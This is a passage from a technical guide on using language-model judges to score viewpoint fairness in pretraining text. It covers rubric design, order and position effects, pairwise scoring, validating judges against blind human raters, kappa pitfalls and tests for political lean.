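    {"objection": "Limited rents may not cover repairs",
     "mark": "misstated",
     "quote": "Landlords threaten to let their buildings rot out of spite."},
    {"objection": "Tenants stay put, so newcomers find fewer vacant flats",
     "mark": "absent", "quote": null},
    {"objection": "Well-off tenants get the same help as poor ones",
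     "mark": "absent", "quote": null}
  ],
  "claims_question_is_settled": false,
  "genre": "blog post",
  "score": 3
}
```

The author answers the main objection but misstates the one about repairs, so she gets a 3. If she had described the repair problem fairly and granted that some landlords would struggle, she would get a 4, but the count of arguments would still be six to two. Later users who don't want to count straw men can also use the record to recalculate the relative imbalance without the misstated objection.

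Because the score follows from the marks by fixed rules, a program can recompute it and flag every record in which the judge gave a different number. This is a useful precaution because the language models that decided appeal cases in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) occasionally named a winner that contradicted the reasoning they had just given.

### One score, several scores or percentages

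A team that wants to score a second quality, such as asymmetric source treatment, could add it to the same prompt, but the judge would then write the second score with the first already in its context. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate 13,508 *New York Times* articles for how engaging and how polarising they were, and checked the ratings against people's on about 1,000 articles. The two ratings were positively correlated, even after controlling for topic. They attribute this to features of the writing, such as tone and structure, but some of the correlation could come from using the same judge for both ratings. Scoring each quality in a separate call reduces that risk.

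Adding criteria doesn't reliably make a judge better. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models choose between pairs of chatbot answers and measured how often their choices matched human ones. On a set of ordinary questions, a rubric with five criteria changed agreement by at most about two percentage points. On a harder set, in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, the rubric cut Llama 3.3's agreement from 66.5% to 58.5%.

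Another format has the model estimate, without a rubric, what percentage of a text supports a proposition and what percentage opposes it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, used this format with GPT-4, without telling it which side the writer was supposed to take. They were testing whether other models stuck to an assigned stance, so the ideal answer was 100% on one side. The format works well for that purpose but poorly for scoring fairness, because the percentages don't show how the judge arrived at them. For the rent-control post, "75% for, 25% against" is right by number of arguments, but a judge that went by word count or by strength might give 85 and 15 or 90 and 10. Like a count of arguments, the percentages also don't measure whether the author described the repair problem fairly.

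### Rating one page or comparing two

Everything so far has the judge rate one page by itself, which researchers call absolute scoring. In pairwise scoring, it reads two pages and picks the better one. QuRating, a project from 2024, is the best-known use of pairwise scoring on pretraining text: a language model compared pairs of texts on qualities such as educational value, and the researchers trained a smaller model to turn those choices into a score for each text. The usual way to do that is the Bradley–Terry model, which looks for scores s that fit

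P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Under this formula, a page that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the comparisons between them. Comparing pages is attractive because it is often easier, for judges as for people, to pick the better of two pages than to say whether one deserves a 3 or a 4.

Pairwise comparison has larger drawbacks for viewpoint fairness. Its scores are relative, so an auditor still needs another method to set a cut-off for reporting what share of a corpus is one-sided. Unless someone first sorted the corpus by question, a judge would also have to compare documents on different questions, such as a post on rent control and a sermon on euthanasia.

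Formatting can also decide close comparisons. Soumik had five language models judge pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and bullet points. The share of choices for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one was 0.10 for GPT-4o and between 0.40 and 0.76 for the other four models. On a sample of these pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. Extraction software varies in how much of a web page's formatting it keeps, so a team that compares pages should strip out the formatting first.

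Absolute scoring is the better default. Comparisons are still useful for checking it on a few hundred pages about the same question.

### Reasons first, and how much of the page to read

The prompt asks for the score last so that its marks are already in the judge's context when it chooses a number. Soumik's experiments support this order for at least one model. When the prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 65.2% on the ordinary questions and from 74.0% to 87.0% on the harder ones. The other four models gained between 0 and 4 points. The experiments involved comparing chatbot answers, and the models are a generation or more old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to fairness scores.

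A judge can read most web pages whole, but sending it only the beginning of a longer document, such as a book or a court judgment, could make a fair advocate look one-sided. Writers often give their own arguments before they turn to the objections. The rent-control post gives its author's six arguments first, so a judge that read only the first half would find no objections and give it a 1.

Cutting a long document into pieces and averaging their scores fails for a similar reason. The opening pieces would each get a 1, and an objection in one piece might be answered in the next. A safer method is to run only the quotation step on overlapping pieces, then have the judge mark the objections and score the document from the combined quotations. This would still miss an objection that the author builds up gradually without stating it in a sentence or two, so a team should test the method on documents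 short enough for the judge to read whole and compare the two sets of scores.

### The order of the sides in the instructions

An order effect is a change in a score that comes only from what the judge reads first. The most obvious one for this prompt could arise in call 2, where the program must list either the supporters or the opponents of rent control first. The score should not depend on that choice, because the post is the same either way.

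Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that measures how naming one side first affects one-sidedness or engagement scores, though a wider search might. The nearest match is *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), in which language models debate whether a news item is fake and a judge scores the debate on a 35-point scale. *Debate-to-Detect* tested changes to the speaking order and to the names of the sides separately, on 200 items, which is the right design. It counted a shift of up to 5 points as strong consistency. A fairness score would need a tighter limit, because 5 points is a seventh of the scale, equivalent to more than half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

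The appeal-court study gives the most detailed figures on two-sided disputes. It used 15 cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Language models wrote arguments for both parties, and 20 judge set-ups decided who should win. When the parties and their arguments swapped places together, the verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials. The table covers five of the 20 set-ups. Its last column shows how often a judge gave its most common verdict on a case when it saw no arguments.

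| Judge | Verdict changed on reversal | First party won | Usual verdict without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 51.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 18.1% | 43.5% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 72% |

GPT-5 nano chose the first party almost exactly half the time, so a check only for a preference between first and second would have found no problem. But its verdict changed in more than half the trials. Mistral's errors clearly favoured whichever party came second.

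Some of these changes would have happened without any reversal, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If a judge gives its usual verdict 92% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree in at most 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15% of cases. Gemini's 11% could therefore be ordinary variation. The same calculation for Claude gives at most 6%, well below its 18%. This is only a rough check, since the prompts without arguments were shorter and might have produced more or less consistent answers.

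*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* cannot settle the question about call 2, because it swapped the parties and their arguments at the same time. It also used deliberately hard cases. Order seems to matter much less on easy ones. In *Maya a1* (2026), moving the answer options through every position changed at most 2.4% of the labels from a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. That test covered three small sets of short items, on which the model was right at least 96% of the time. Marking whether an author answered an objection or only mentioned it is probably between these two kinds of case in difficulty.

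### The order inside the document

A document also presents one side before the other, and some judges are very sensitive to the order. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about science and technology, one side true and the other false. Judges read each transcript in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B picked the true side 83.3% of the time when it came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant difference.

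In these debates, the two sides wrote each round at the same time. In earlier experiments by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying, and judges favoured the second speaker. So the direction of the effect depends on the format, and most essays resemble neither kind of debate.

Other studies found weaker order effects. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents debate whether a document is relevant to a search query. Swapping which stance went first left 654 of 676 labels (96.7%) unchanged, and the 22 changes went in both directions. But the test covered only cases where the agents had reached a consensus, which were presumably easier. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes early in a debate if the Republican agent spoke first, and more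 left-leaning ones if the Democrat did. The difference had disappeared by the closing remarks. This study measured the agents' own attitudes, not their ratings of a text.

This order is part of the document, so nobody can randomise it in a real corpus. Shuffling a page's paragraphs before scoring would create new problems. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) shuffled the arguments within debates while preserving which argument attacked or supported which, and Llama 3 70B generally became worse at ranking their strength. A more practical approach is to write perhaps a hundred test texts that still make sense when their two halves are swapped, score both versions of each, and reject any judge whose scores differ much between versions. On this evidence, the smallest open models look risky, although they are the cheapest to run.

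### Two documents side by side

In pairwise scoring, the order of the two documents can affect which one the judge picks. Soumik measured this by showing each judge 50 pairs of identical answers and allowing it to declare a tie. The first answer's share of choices exceeded the second's by at most 0.04, much less than older studies had found. But a tie is easy to call when the answers are identical, and Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine judges always picked the first option in pairwise tasks.

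The usual remedy is to ask twice with the documents swapped, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and otherwise record a tie. On the ordinary questions, this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points, and the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the harder set, it lowered agreement for all five models, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. One answer in each pair in that set is clearly better, so every tie counts as an error, even when one of the two verdicts was correct.

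A better prompt reduces the number of ties that swapping produces. With the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of the ordinary questions after swapping. When the prompt also asked for reasons and rubric scores, ties fell to 12.5% and agreement rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

### Reversing the scale

The last order effect comes from the direction of the rating scale. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. In one run, 1 meant very negative and 5 very positive. In the other, they reversed the numbering, changed the 25 worked examples in the prompt to match, and converted the answers back to the original scale. The share of labels that differed between the two runs ranged from 8.5% (for GPT-5.4) to 19.5% (for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick).

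They also ran identical prompts twice, with the models' normal randomness on, to see how many labels would change even when the order of the sides stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none of its labels on repetition and 10.5% on reversal. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16% on repetition and 21% on reversal, a difference small enough to be chance. For six of the ten models, reversal changed significantly more labels than repetition did.

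The arrangement of worked examples affected the labels more than the numbering did. Rearranging the examples changed 10% to 33% of labels, and moving some or all of them after the sentence being labeled changed 13.5% to 61.5%. A team that adds examples to its rubric should keep them in one fixed place, before the document.

Wang and colleagues tried two standard corrections that estimate a model's habitual preference for certain answers and remove it. Neither reduced the effect of reversing the numbers. A format based on comparisons within a list cut the share of changed labels by 18.1 percentage points with little loss of accuracy, but it worked unevenly on other models. A scale with fewer points was the only change to the set-up that consistently improved both accuracy and stability.

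Using words instead of numbers raised the share of changed labels by 59.5 percentage points. This is a concern for prompts like the one in *Stance Drift* (2026), which has the model choose a label in words, such as "Agree strongly", and then convert it to a letter, so that it attends to the meaning. The set-ups differ enough that the result may not apply, but it is a reason not to assume that words are safer.

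For the rent-control rubric, the judge never needs to see the five-point scale, because a program can compute the score from the marks. The order in which step 5 lists the five marks could still affect the result, but the program can shuffle it.

### A test for order effects

To test call 2, a team scores every text in a sample twice, once with the supporters named first and once with the opponents named first. For each text, let d be the score with supporters first minus the score with opponents first. The team reports two figures for n texts:

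mean shift = (sum of all d) / n

share changed = (number of texts where d is not 0) / n

If a text gets a number in one order and "not applicable" in the other, it counts as changed but stays out of the mean. In an invented example, a judge scores 200 posts on rent control, half for and half against, and every change is one point.

| Posts | Higher with supporters first | Lower with supporters first | Same | Mean shift | Share changed |
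|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for rent control | 25 | 5 | 70 | +0.20 | 30% |
| 100 against rent control | 5 | 15 | 80 | −0.10 | 20% |
| All 200 | 30 | 20 | 150 | +0.05 | 25% |

The overall mean shift is (30 − 20) / 200 = 0.05 points. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is about 0.035, so a shift of this size could easily be chance. But posts for and against rent control shift in opposite directions, and naming the supporters first widens the gap between them by 0.3 points. Someone who ran only that order might attribute the gap to political bias in the judge. Reports should therefore always give the figures separately for each side.

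A quarter of the labels changed, and some of those changes are noise. If the team reruns the prompt with the sides in the same order and 10% of the labels change, the order of the sides accounts for roughly the other 15 percentage points.

The swap also has to change one thing at a time. If "position 1" always means the side named first, the team can't distinguish a preference for the first side from a preference for the number 1. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) addresses a similar problem by testing every combination of two orders and two sets of labels. It converts the answers back to a common labelling before pooling them, and keeps the results for each labelling as a separate check. For a fairness prompt, this takes four calls per text, which is practical on a sample of 200.

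Once the team knows the size of the effect, it can average or randomise. Averaging means running both orders on every text and taking the mean, so a post that scores 3 and 4 gets 3.5. Treating every disagreement as a tie would lose that information. A post whose score depends on the order may also be on the border between two grades. In a similar example from *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o picked option A both when A was $3,000 and B was a car and when the two were swapped. The paper interprets this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose, and averaging over both orders made the paper's account of the models' preferences more accurate on new questions.

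Running both orders doubles the scoring calls, though the contestedness check still runs only once per page. The 200 posts need 400 scoring calls, and a sample as large as the 460,000 pages that Penedo and colleagues labelled for FineWeb-Edu would need 920,000. Choosing the order at random for each page requires only one scoring call per page. Over many pages, this gives about the same average score as running both orders, but each page's score still contains the error from its order. Random ordering is good enough for an audit that reports only averages for a corpus. For labels that a student model will learn from, or for a filter that deletes pages, averaging the scores from both orders is worth the money if the test shows a sizeable effect.

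The team has to repeat the test whenever it rewrites the prompt, because an effect measured with one wording may not hold for another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), gpt-5-mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it had to restate its answer openly, and towards the last option by 23.3 points when the same kind of question required a yes or no.

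## Checking the judge against human raters

A judge can give the same score whichever side the prompt names first and still be wrong, so a team also has to compare the judge's scores with people's. That comparison means little unless people can judge one-sidedness reasonably well, which is less certain than it might seem.

### How well people notice one-sidedness

The most direct evidence comes from a crowd experiment by Palomino and colleagues, who knew the right answers in advance because they built the texts themselves. They took arguments from the debate website Debatepedia and made 40 pairs of four-argument texts, each pair on one topic, such as tidal energy or banning phones in cars. Each text had all four arguments on one side, three against one, or two against two. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read both texts side by side and judged which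 was more biased. They could also answer "equally", which was correct for 19 of the 40 pairs. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

The experiment had 571 participants and produced 720 judgments. Nine workers judged each pair. Each worker saw four pairs, so 180 people could have supplied all 720 judgments. The checks for rushed or careless work may therefore have removed most of the participants.

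The task had two versions. In the first, workers judged two pairs with no help. For the third pair, they first had to say which text had more arguments for the proposal and which had more against it. For the fourth, they labelled every argument, and the screen coloured each one to match its label. In the second version, workers read an explanation of why the balance of arguments matters, passed a test in labelling arguments, and then did the same steps in order from easiest to hardest.

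| Help with the question | Correct without training | Correct with training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 58% |
| Compare the number of arguments on each side first | 55% | 67% |
| Label every argument first | 64% | 74% |
| Average over all pairs | 52% | 64% |

Palomino and colleagues conclude that people can perceive extreme imbalance but need light training or a visual aid to perceive subtler imbalance. Their figures support the claim about subtler imbalance better than the claim about extreme imbalance. Workers without training or help did barely better than guessing. They were right about 60% of the time when one text was entirely one-sided and the other balanced, and 52% to 56% of the time when the gap was smaller. Training and hints made more difference to accuracy than the size of the gap did.

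Workers found it hardest to recognise that two texts were equally one-sided. When both texts in the first pair argued for a single side, only 11% of untrained workers gave the right answer without help. Some of their written reasons suggest they were judging something other than one-sidedness. One worker chose a text about animal testing because it had "a more emotional argument chain".

The benefit of training may be smaller than it looks in the table, because workers had to pass the labelling test before they could do the second version. Workers who labelled arguments well also judged the pairs much better (59% against 31% in the first version, 67% against 42% in the second), so the test may have raised the average just by excluding weaker workers. Education made no measurable difference.

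Palomino and colleagues shuffled the arguments and included no replies to them, so their experiment covers counting arguments but not engagement with counterarguments. It still suggests that raters should work through the document in steps, as the judge does, because people answer poorly when simply asked about bias. Human labels can also be wrong. Even trained workers who had just labelled every argument made mistakes about a quarter of the time. Stab and Gurevych's annotators did much better on the narrower question of whether an essay contained any opposing argument.

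### How often judges agree with people

None of the comparisons below tests counterargument engagement itself. Each one shows that judges can, or can't, do some part of the job.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* has the only check against human raters that uses pretraining documents. Llama-3-70B rated from 1 to 5 how strongly a document supported a Supreme Court decision, and a research assistant rated 60 of the documents with the same instructions. The assistant's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with Llama's. A second person also rated 20 of the 60, which may be why the main text gives the total as 80. The two people's ratings of those 20 correlated at 0.76, so the judge seems nearly as close to a person as a second person is. But the samples are very small, and by a rough calculation the plausible range is 0.5 to 0.8 for the first correlation and 0.4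 to 0.9 for the second.

Spearman's correlation also compares only the order in which two raters rank documents. If a judge scored four pages 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a person scored them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would be 1, although they never gave the same score. A developer who deletes every page below 3 would keep three of those pages using the judge's scores but only two using the person's. The study shows that a judge can tell which conclusion a web document supports. It provides little evidence about whether a judge can score counterargument engagement, because a document can earn a 5 for support whether its author answers every objection or ignores them all.

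Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) tested a judgement closer to fairness in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*. They had seven small open models write articles under real economic headlines, each from a socialist, a capitalist and a neutral perspective. Ten postgraduate researchers and the models then used the same guidelines to try to pick the neutral article out of each of about 167 sets of three. The models picked the article written from the neutral prompt 68% to 85% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

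The models' picks matched the human raters' picks less often than they matched the original prompts, with kappa between 0.40 and 0.47 against the raters. If a third of the picks would match by chance, a model and the raters chose the same article in only about 60% to 65% of the sets. The raters may have missed some neutral articles, or some of the "neutral" articles may have had a slant that the raters noticed. Either way, accuracy against an intended answer can't replace a comparison with people. In a related task, Kennedy and colleagues found that annotators' labels matched the intended perspective for 75% of 500 articles.

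This task covers neutral wording and framing, but not whether an author answers objections. It is also easier than scoring a corpus, because the judge is given three versions of the same story and told that one is meant to be neutral.

Wikipedia's neutrality rule is a stricter test, because it asks editors to describe disputes without taking sides and to give views space in proportion to their support in reliable sources. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) gave language models this rule and had them classify edits as biased or neutral. On a set split evenly between the two, the models were right 64% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.28. Some models called too many edits biased and others too few, which is a difference in judge severity. Many of the edits change only a word or two, so the result mostly concerns wording, and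 the models are several generations old. Still, the result shows that a model can apply a standard badly even when the standard is written in its prompt.

### Which documents cause the disagreement

An average agreement figure can hide disagreement concentrated in particular documents or among particular raters. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) examined both possibilities in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, using four datasets in which people had rated comments or emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. Three language models labelled the same texts with three prompts each, producing over 75,000 labels to compare with individual raters' judgments.

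For each text, they measured how much the people disagreed, using normalised entropy:

disagreement = −Σ p log p / log n

Here p is the share of people who chose a given label and n is the number of possible labels. If nine out of ten people call a comment toxic, disagreement is 0.47. If they split five to five, it is 1, the maximum. Disagreement was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with a given person. The choice of model came next, and the prompt mattered somewhat less. Gender, race and education made little difference, and which group the models agreed with more often varied between datasets.

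This result is partly arithmetic, because when raters split five to five, no judge can agree with more than half of them. A judge that agrees with 60% of raters may be poor if the raters agree with each other 90% of the time, but excellent if they agree with each other 60% of the time. Interpreting judge-human agreement therefore requires knowing how often humans agree with each other on the same documents.

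The result is less reassuring about raters' political views, which Brown and colleagues did not test. Rating the politeness of an email is also very different from rating how fairly a page on abortion treats the other side. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters could easily disagree about fairness even when men and women agree about politeness.

### Why raters shouldn't see the judge's answer

Some teams check a judge by showing people its output and asking whether it is acceptable. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Media Bias Detector*, describe a website that uses GPT-4o to label the topic, tone and political lean of articles from ten prominent online news publishers. Their annotators read the model's responses and assess whether they are coherent and sound, instead of labeling the articles blind. The researchers justify this by saying that reasonable people often disagree when they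 label a whole article, so high agreement is hard to reach and no single right answer exists.

Showing raters the judge's answers and asking whether they approve is a sensible way to catch blunders, such as an article about tennis filed under elections. But approval is a lower standard than agreement, because raters may accept an answer they would not have given. Someone who would have given a post about rent control a 2 might see the judge's 3, find the reasons plausible and approve it. With enough raters like that, a team could report 95% approval for a judge whose scores rarely match the ones raters would have chosen.

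The judge's answer can also change what people think. In an experiment reported in *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 Americans each read three short news excerpts about the same story. The excerpts came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, as rated by the company AllSides. Participants labelled each excerpt left, centre or right. They then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, and labelled the excerpt again.

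| Measure, over 372 judgments | Before seeing GPT-4o's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Participants agree with GPT-4o | 61% | 72% |
| The same, where GPT-4o's label differs from the outlet's rating | 55% | 68% |
| Participants' labels match the outlet's rating | 47% | 47% |
| Agreement among participants (alpha) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.29 | 5.75 |

After reading the model's answers, participants agreed more with the model and with each other and felt surer of their own answers, but their labels matched the outlets' ratings no more often than before. If a team had validated GPT-4o this way and published the agreement measured after participants had read its answers, that reading alone would have raised kappa from roughly 0.40 to 0.57, assuming about 35% of labels would match by chance.

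No group labelled the excerpts twice without seeing the model's answer, so a second reading might account for some of the changes, though probably not many. Of the 51 labels that changed, 42 moved to GPT-4o's label and, judging by the reported percentages, only three moved away from it. An outlet's rating is also a crude standard for a single article, so some participants may have been right to change their minds, but researchers can't use a validation exercise to separate those changes from mistaken ones.

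Longer explanations had a stronger effect. Participants changed 37 of 186 labels after a three-point explanation and 14 of 186 after a single sentence, about a threefold difference in odds. The fairness prompt produces a more detailed record than either, with a quotation and a mark for every objection, so it would probably be very persuasive even if the marks were wrong. Participants had also chosen a label before they saw the model's. People who see the model's label first have no earlier judgment to defend, so they might be easier to sway, though the experiment didn't test this.

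Human raters do disagree with one another, as Wang, Haider and colleagues worry. A team can measure this disagreement by collecting several blind ratings per document, from people who haven't seen the judge's answer. Showing raters the answer first hides the disagreement. The team can still show them the judge's record afterwards to find out why they disagreed, as long as it computes agreement from the blind ratings.

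### Choosing the documents

The sample should come from the filtered corpus that the judge will score, and raters should read the same extracted text as the judge. News articles and student essays are easier to obtain, but they are better written and more uniform than most of the web. A judge might do well on them and fail on a forum thread or a page with half its paragraphs missing.

The sample should draw more heavily from documents that pass the contestedness check, because a simple random sample would waste most of the raters' time. If 5% of documents address a disputed question, 600 random documents contain about 30 worth scoring. The sample should also include some documents that fail the check, so that raters can find disputed documents it wrongly rejected.

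For example, suppose a team draws 20,000 documents at random and the judge marks 1,000 of them as contested. Raters read 400 of these, chosen at random, and 200 of the other 19,000. They find that 360 of the 400 are contested (90%), as are 4 of the 200 (2%). These rates imply that the judge found 900 contested documents and missed 380. It therefore found only about 70% of the contested documents, even though 98% of those it left unmarked were not contested. The estimate of 380 is shaky because it depends on four documents, so a team that needs a precise figure should have raters read more of the unmarked documents.

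The contested part of the sample also has to cover several topics and both sides of each. If web pages on a question lean heavily one way, the team should draw extra documents from the less common side and record how often it sampled each side, so that it can weight the results to match the corpus. Two hundred documents per side are enough to compare the sides overall. Spread over eight topics, that leaves only 25 per side on each topic, which is enough to detect a serious failure but not a small difference.

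Some of the documents should have a known correct score. To make one, the team can take a page whose author states one objection and answers it well, then delete the reply. The edited page should score 2 under the rubric. If the raters give it a 2 and the judge doesn't, the judge is wrong, even if its average agreement with the raters is high. If the raters also get it wrong, they need better training.

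### Choosing and training the raters

Each document needs ratings from people on different political sides, which convenience samples rarely provide. Kennedy and colleagues' ten annotators were all postgraduate researchers in computer science or a related field. The 124 participants in *The Explanation Makes Sense* included 68 Democrats and 21 Republicans. Democrats would usually decide a majority vote among such participants, so a judge could match the "human" label and still disagree with most Republicans.

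A reasonable minimum is six ratings per document: two from people on the left, two from people on the right and two from people who identify with neither. At five minutes per rating, rating 400 contested documents takes 200 hours. Political labels differ between countries, so a team scoring a multilingual corpus would have to recruit raters separately for each language. On a question that doesn't divide people by party, such as how to teach reading, the raters should be chosen to differ on that question instead.

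Raters should follow the same steps as the judge and use the same five marks for objections. They first do a practice round on documents outside the sample and discuss their mistakes. They then rate the sample alone, without seeing the judge's scores or each other's.

Training seems to make a large difference, though the evidence is indirect. Two trained researchers on the team of Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues independently labelled the same 60 excerpts as the crowd, using standardised definitions. Their alpha was 0.93, compared with 0.18 for the crowd. Their few disagreements were mostly about where "centre" ended and rarely about direction. Two people on one research team may share habits that strangers don't, so trained strangers would probably agree less. If training is too thorough, raters may learn to reproduce the trainer's opinion about which objections matter. Letting people from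 both sides correct the list of objections before training starts makes this less likely.

An entry test can remove careless raters, as it did in Palomino and colleagues' second version, but the team should record how many people on each political side fail. If the test text criticises one party and that party's supporters fail more often, the test may be selecting raters by their politics as well as their skill.

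### When 90% agreement means little

Raw agreement flatters a judge when one answer dominates, and on web text the dominant answer is "not applicable". Kappa alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a judge and one person each rate 200 documents, and the team groups the scores into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5):

| | Person: not applicable | Person: low | Person: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
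| **Judge: not applicable** | 170 | 3 | 2 | 175 |
| **Judge: low** | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| **Judge: high** | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 175 | 13 | 12 | 200 |

They match on 170 + 5 + 5 = 180 documents, or 90%. To get kappa, the team first works out how many matches to expect by chance from the totals:

p_e = (175/200)² + (13/200)² + (12/200)² ≈ 0.773

κ = (0.90 − 0.773) / (1 − 0.773) ≈ 0.56

Many researchers would call 0.56 moderate agreement and carry on. But 170 of the 180 matches are recipes, manuals and other pages that neither of them scored. Both gave a score to only 20 documents, and they matched on 10 of those. For these 20, each of them gave 10 low scores and 10 high ones, so chance alone would produce 10 matches:

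κ = (0.50 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0

The judge agrees with the human rater on fairness, the quality the team wants to measure, no more often than chance would predict. Kappa over all 200 documents hides this almost as much as the raw percentage does, because it also credits the judge for recognising that documents such as recipes are not contested. Reporting kappa separately for contestedness and fairness avoids this problem. The judge and the person match on whether a document is contested for 190 of the 200 documents, giving a good kappa of 0.77. Kappa for the fairness score is 0 among the documents that both consider contested.

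Twenty documents are too few to be conclusive, since the second figure could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction. With 300 contested documents, the margin would be about 0.1, which is another reason to oversample them.

On the full scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by its size, usually the square of the gap, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scales that does much the same for several raters. Since either figure can be high when most errors are small, a team that plans to delete pages should also report how often the judge and the human raters put pages on the same side of its cut-off.

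### Comparing like with like

The main comparison is between the judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. It's easy to tilt this in the judge's favour by accident. Suppose three raters and a judge each give the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors and only two possible answers. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

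The majority of the three raters is right 89.6% of the time, so the judge agrees with it more often:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 0.74

The judge appears better than a person, at 74% against 68%, although both make the same number of errors. The team can avoid this by comparing the judge with one rater at a time and averaging the results, as it does for pairs of people.

If people agree well with each other but not with the judge, the judge or its prompt needs improvement. If people disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the judge, a better model won't help, because the rubric leaves too much to interpretation. The same may be true of Wessel and colleagues' study, where participants often disagreed about context bias even under the same definition.

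The team should then repeat the comparison for each topic and for each side that the documents favour. An overall kappa of 0.5 could combine 0.65 for pages that favour gun control with 0.35 for pages that oppose it. A large gap between the sides doesn't prove that the judge is biased, since documents on one side could be harder to rate, but people's agreement with each other on the same documents would show whether they are. The team should also calculate the judge's agreement with left-leaning and right-leaning raters separately.

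### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two averages does not establish how close they need to be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether the judge would represent a group of raters at least as well as one of the group's own members does.

The test needs at least three raters. It sets one of them aside and goes through the documents that this person rated. For each document, it compares the person's score with the other raters' scores, then does the same with the judge's score. The judge gets a point if it is at least as close to the others as the person is, and the person gets a point if the reverse is true, so a tie gives a point to both. Dividing by the number of documents gives two rates, ρ_judge and ρ_person. The judge wins against this person if a statistical test supports

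ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε

The allowance ε is included because a judge is cheaper and faster than a person, so a user might accept slightly worse ratings from it. The paper suggests 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The procedure sets each rater aside in turn and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes overall if it wins against at least half of the raters.

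The test is clearly better than choosing a kappa threshold by feel, but uncontested pages can distort it too. Suppose 90 of 100 documents are recipes and similar pages that everyone marks "not applicable", so the judge and the person tie on all of them. If the judge does worse than the person on all ten contested documents, ρ_judge is 0.90 and ρ_person is 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is well within an allowance of 0.2, so the judge still wins. The test should therefore cover only contested documents.

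The test also can't detect a judge that takes sides. If three left-leaning and three right-leaning raters split along political lines on every contested page, a judge that always gives the left-leaning raters' score wins against all six. When the test sets aside a left-leaning rater, the judge ties with that rater because they gave the same score. When it sets aside a right-leaning rater, three of the five remaining raters lean left, so the judge is closer to the group than that rater is. A judge that always sided with the right would do equally well. On a question that divides people by party, a team has to run the test separately within each political group, with at least three raters from each side on every document, and require the judge to pass in both.

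## Testing whether the judge favours one political side

A judge can agree well with human raters and still favour pages from one political side. A team can test for this directly by giving the judge texts that treat their opponents equally well but argue for opposite conclusions.

### Lean, severity and self-preference

A judge has a lean if it systematically scores equally fair texts differently depending on which political side they favour. Its severity is how readily it rates texts as biased, whichever side they favour. In the invented example below, three judges score the same 200 posts on rent control from 1 to 5. Half the posts argue for rent control and half against, and the two halves are equally fair to the opposing view.

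| Judge | Mean score, posts for rent control | Mean score, posts against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| C | 3.2 | 2.8 | +0.4 |

Judges A and B differ by 1.2 points in severity, but neither favours a side. If a developer deleted every page that scored below 3, judge B would probably remove far more pages than judge A, but in similar numbers from each side. Judge C is the only one that favours a side, although it looks moderate because its overall average of 3.0 lies between the other two.

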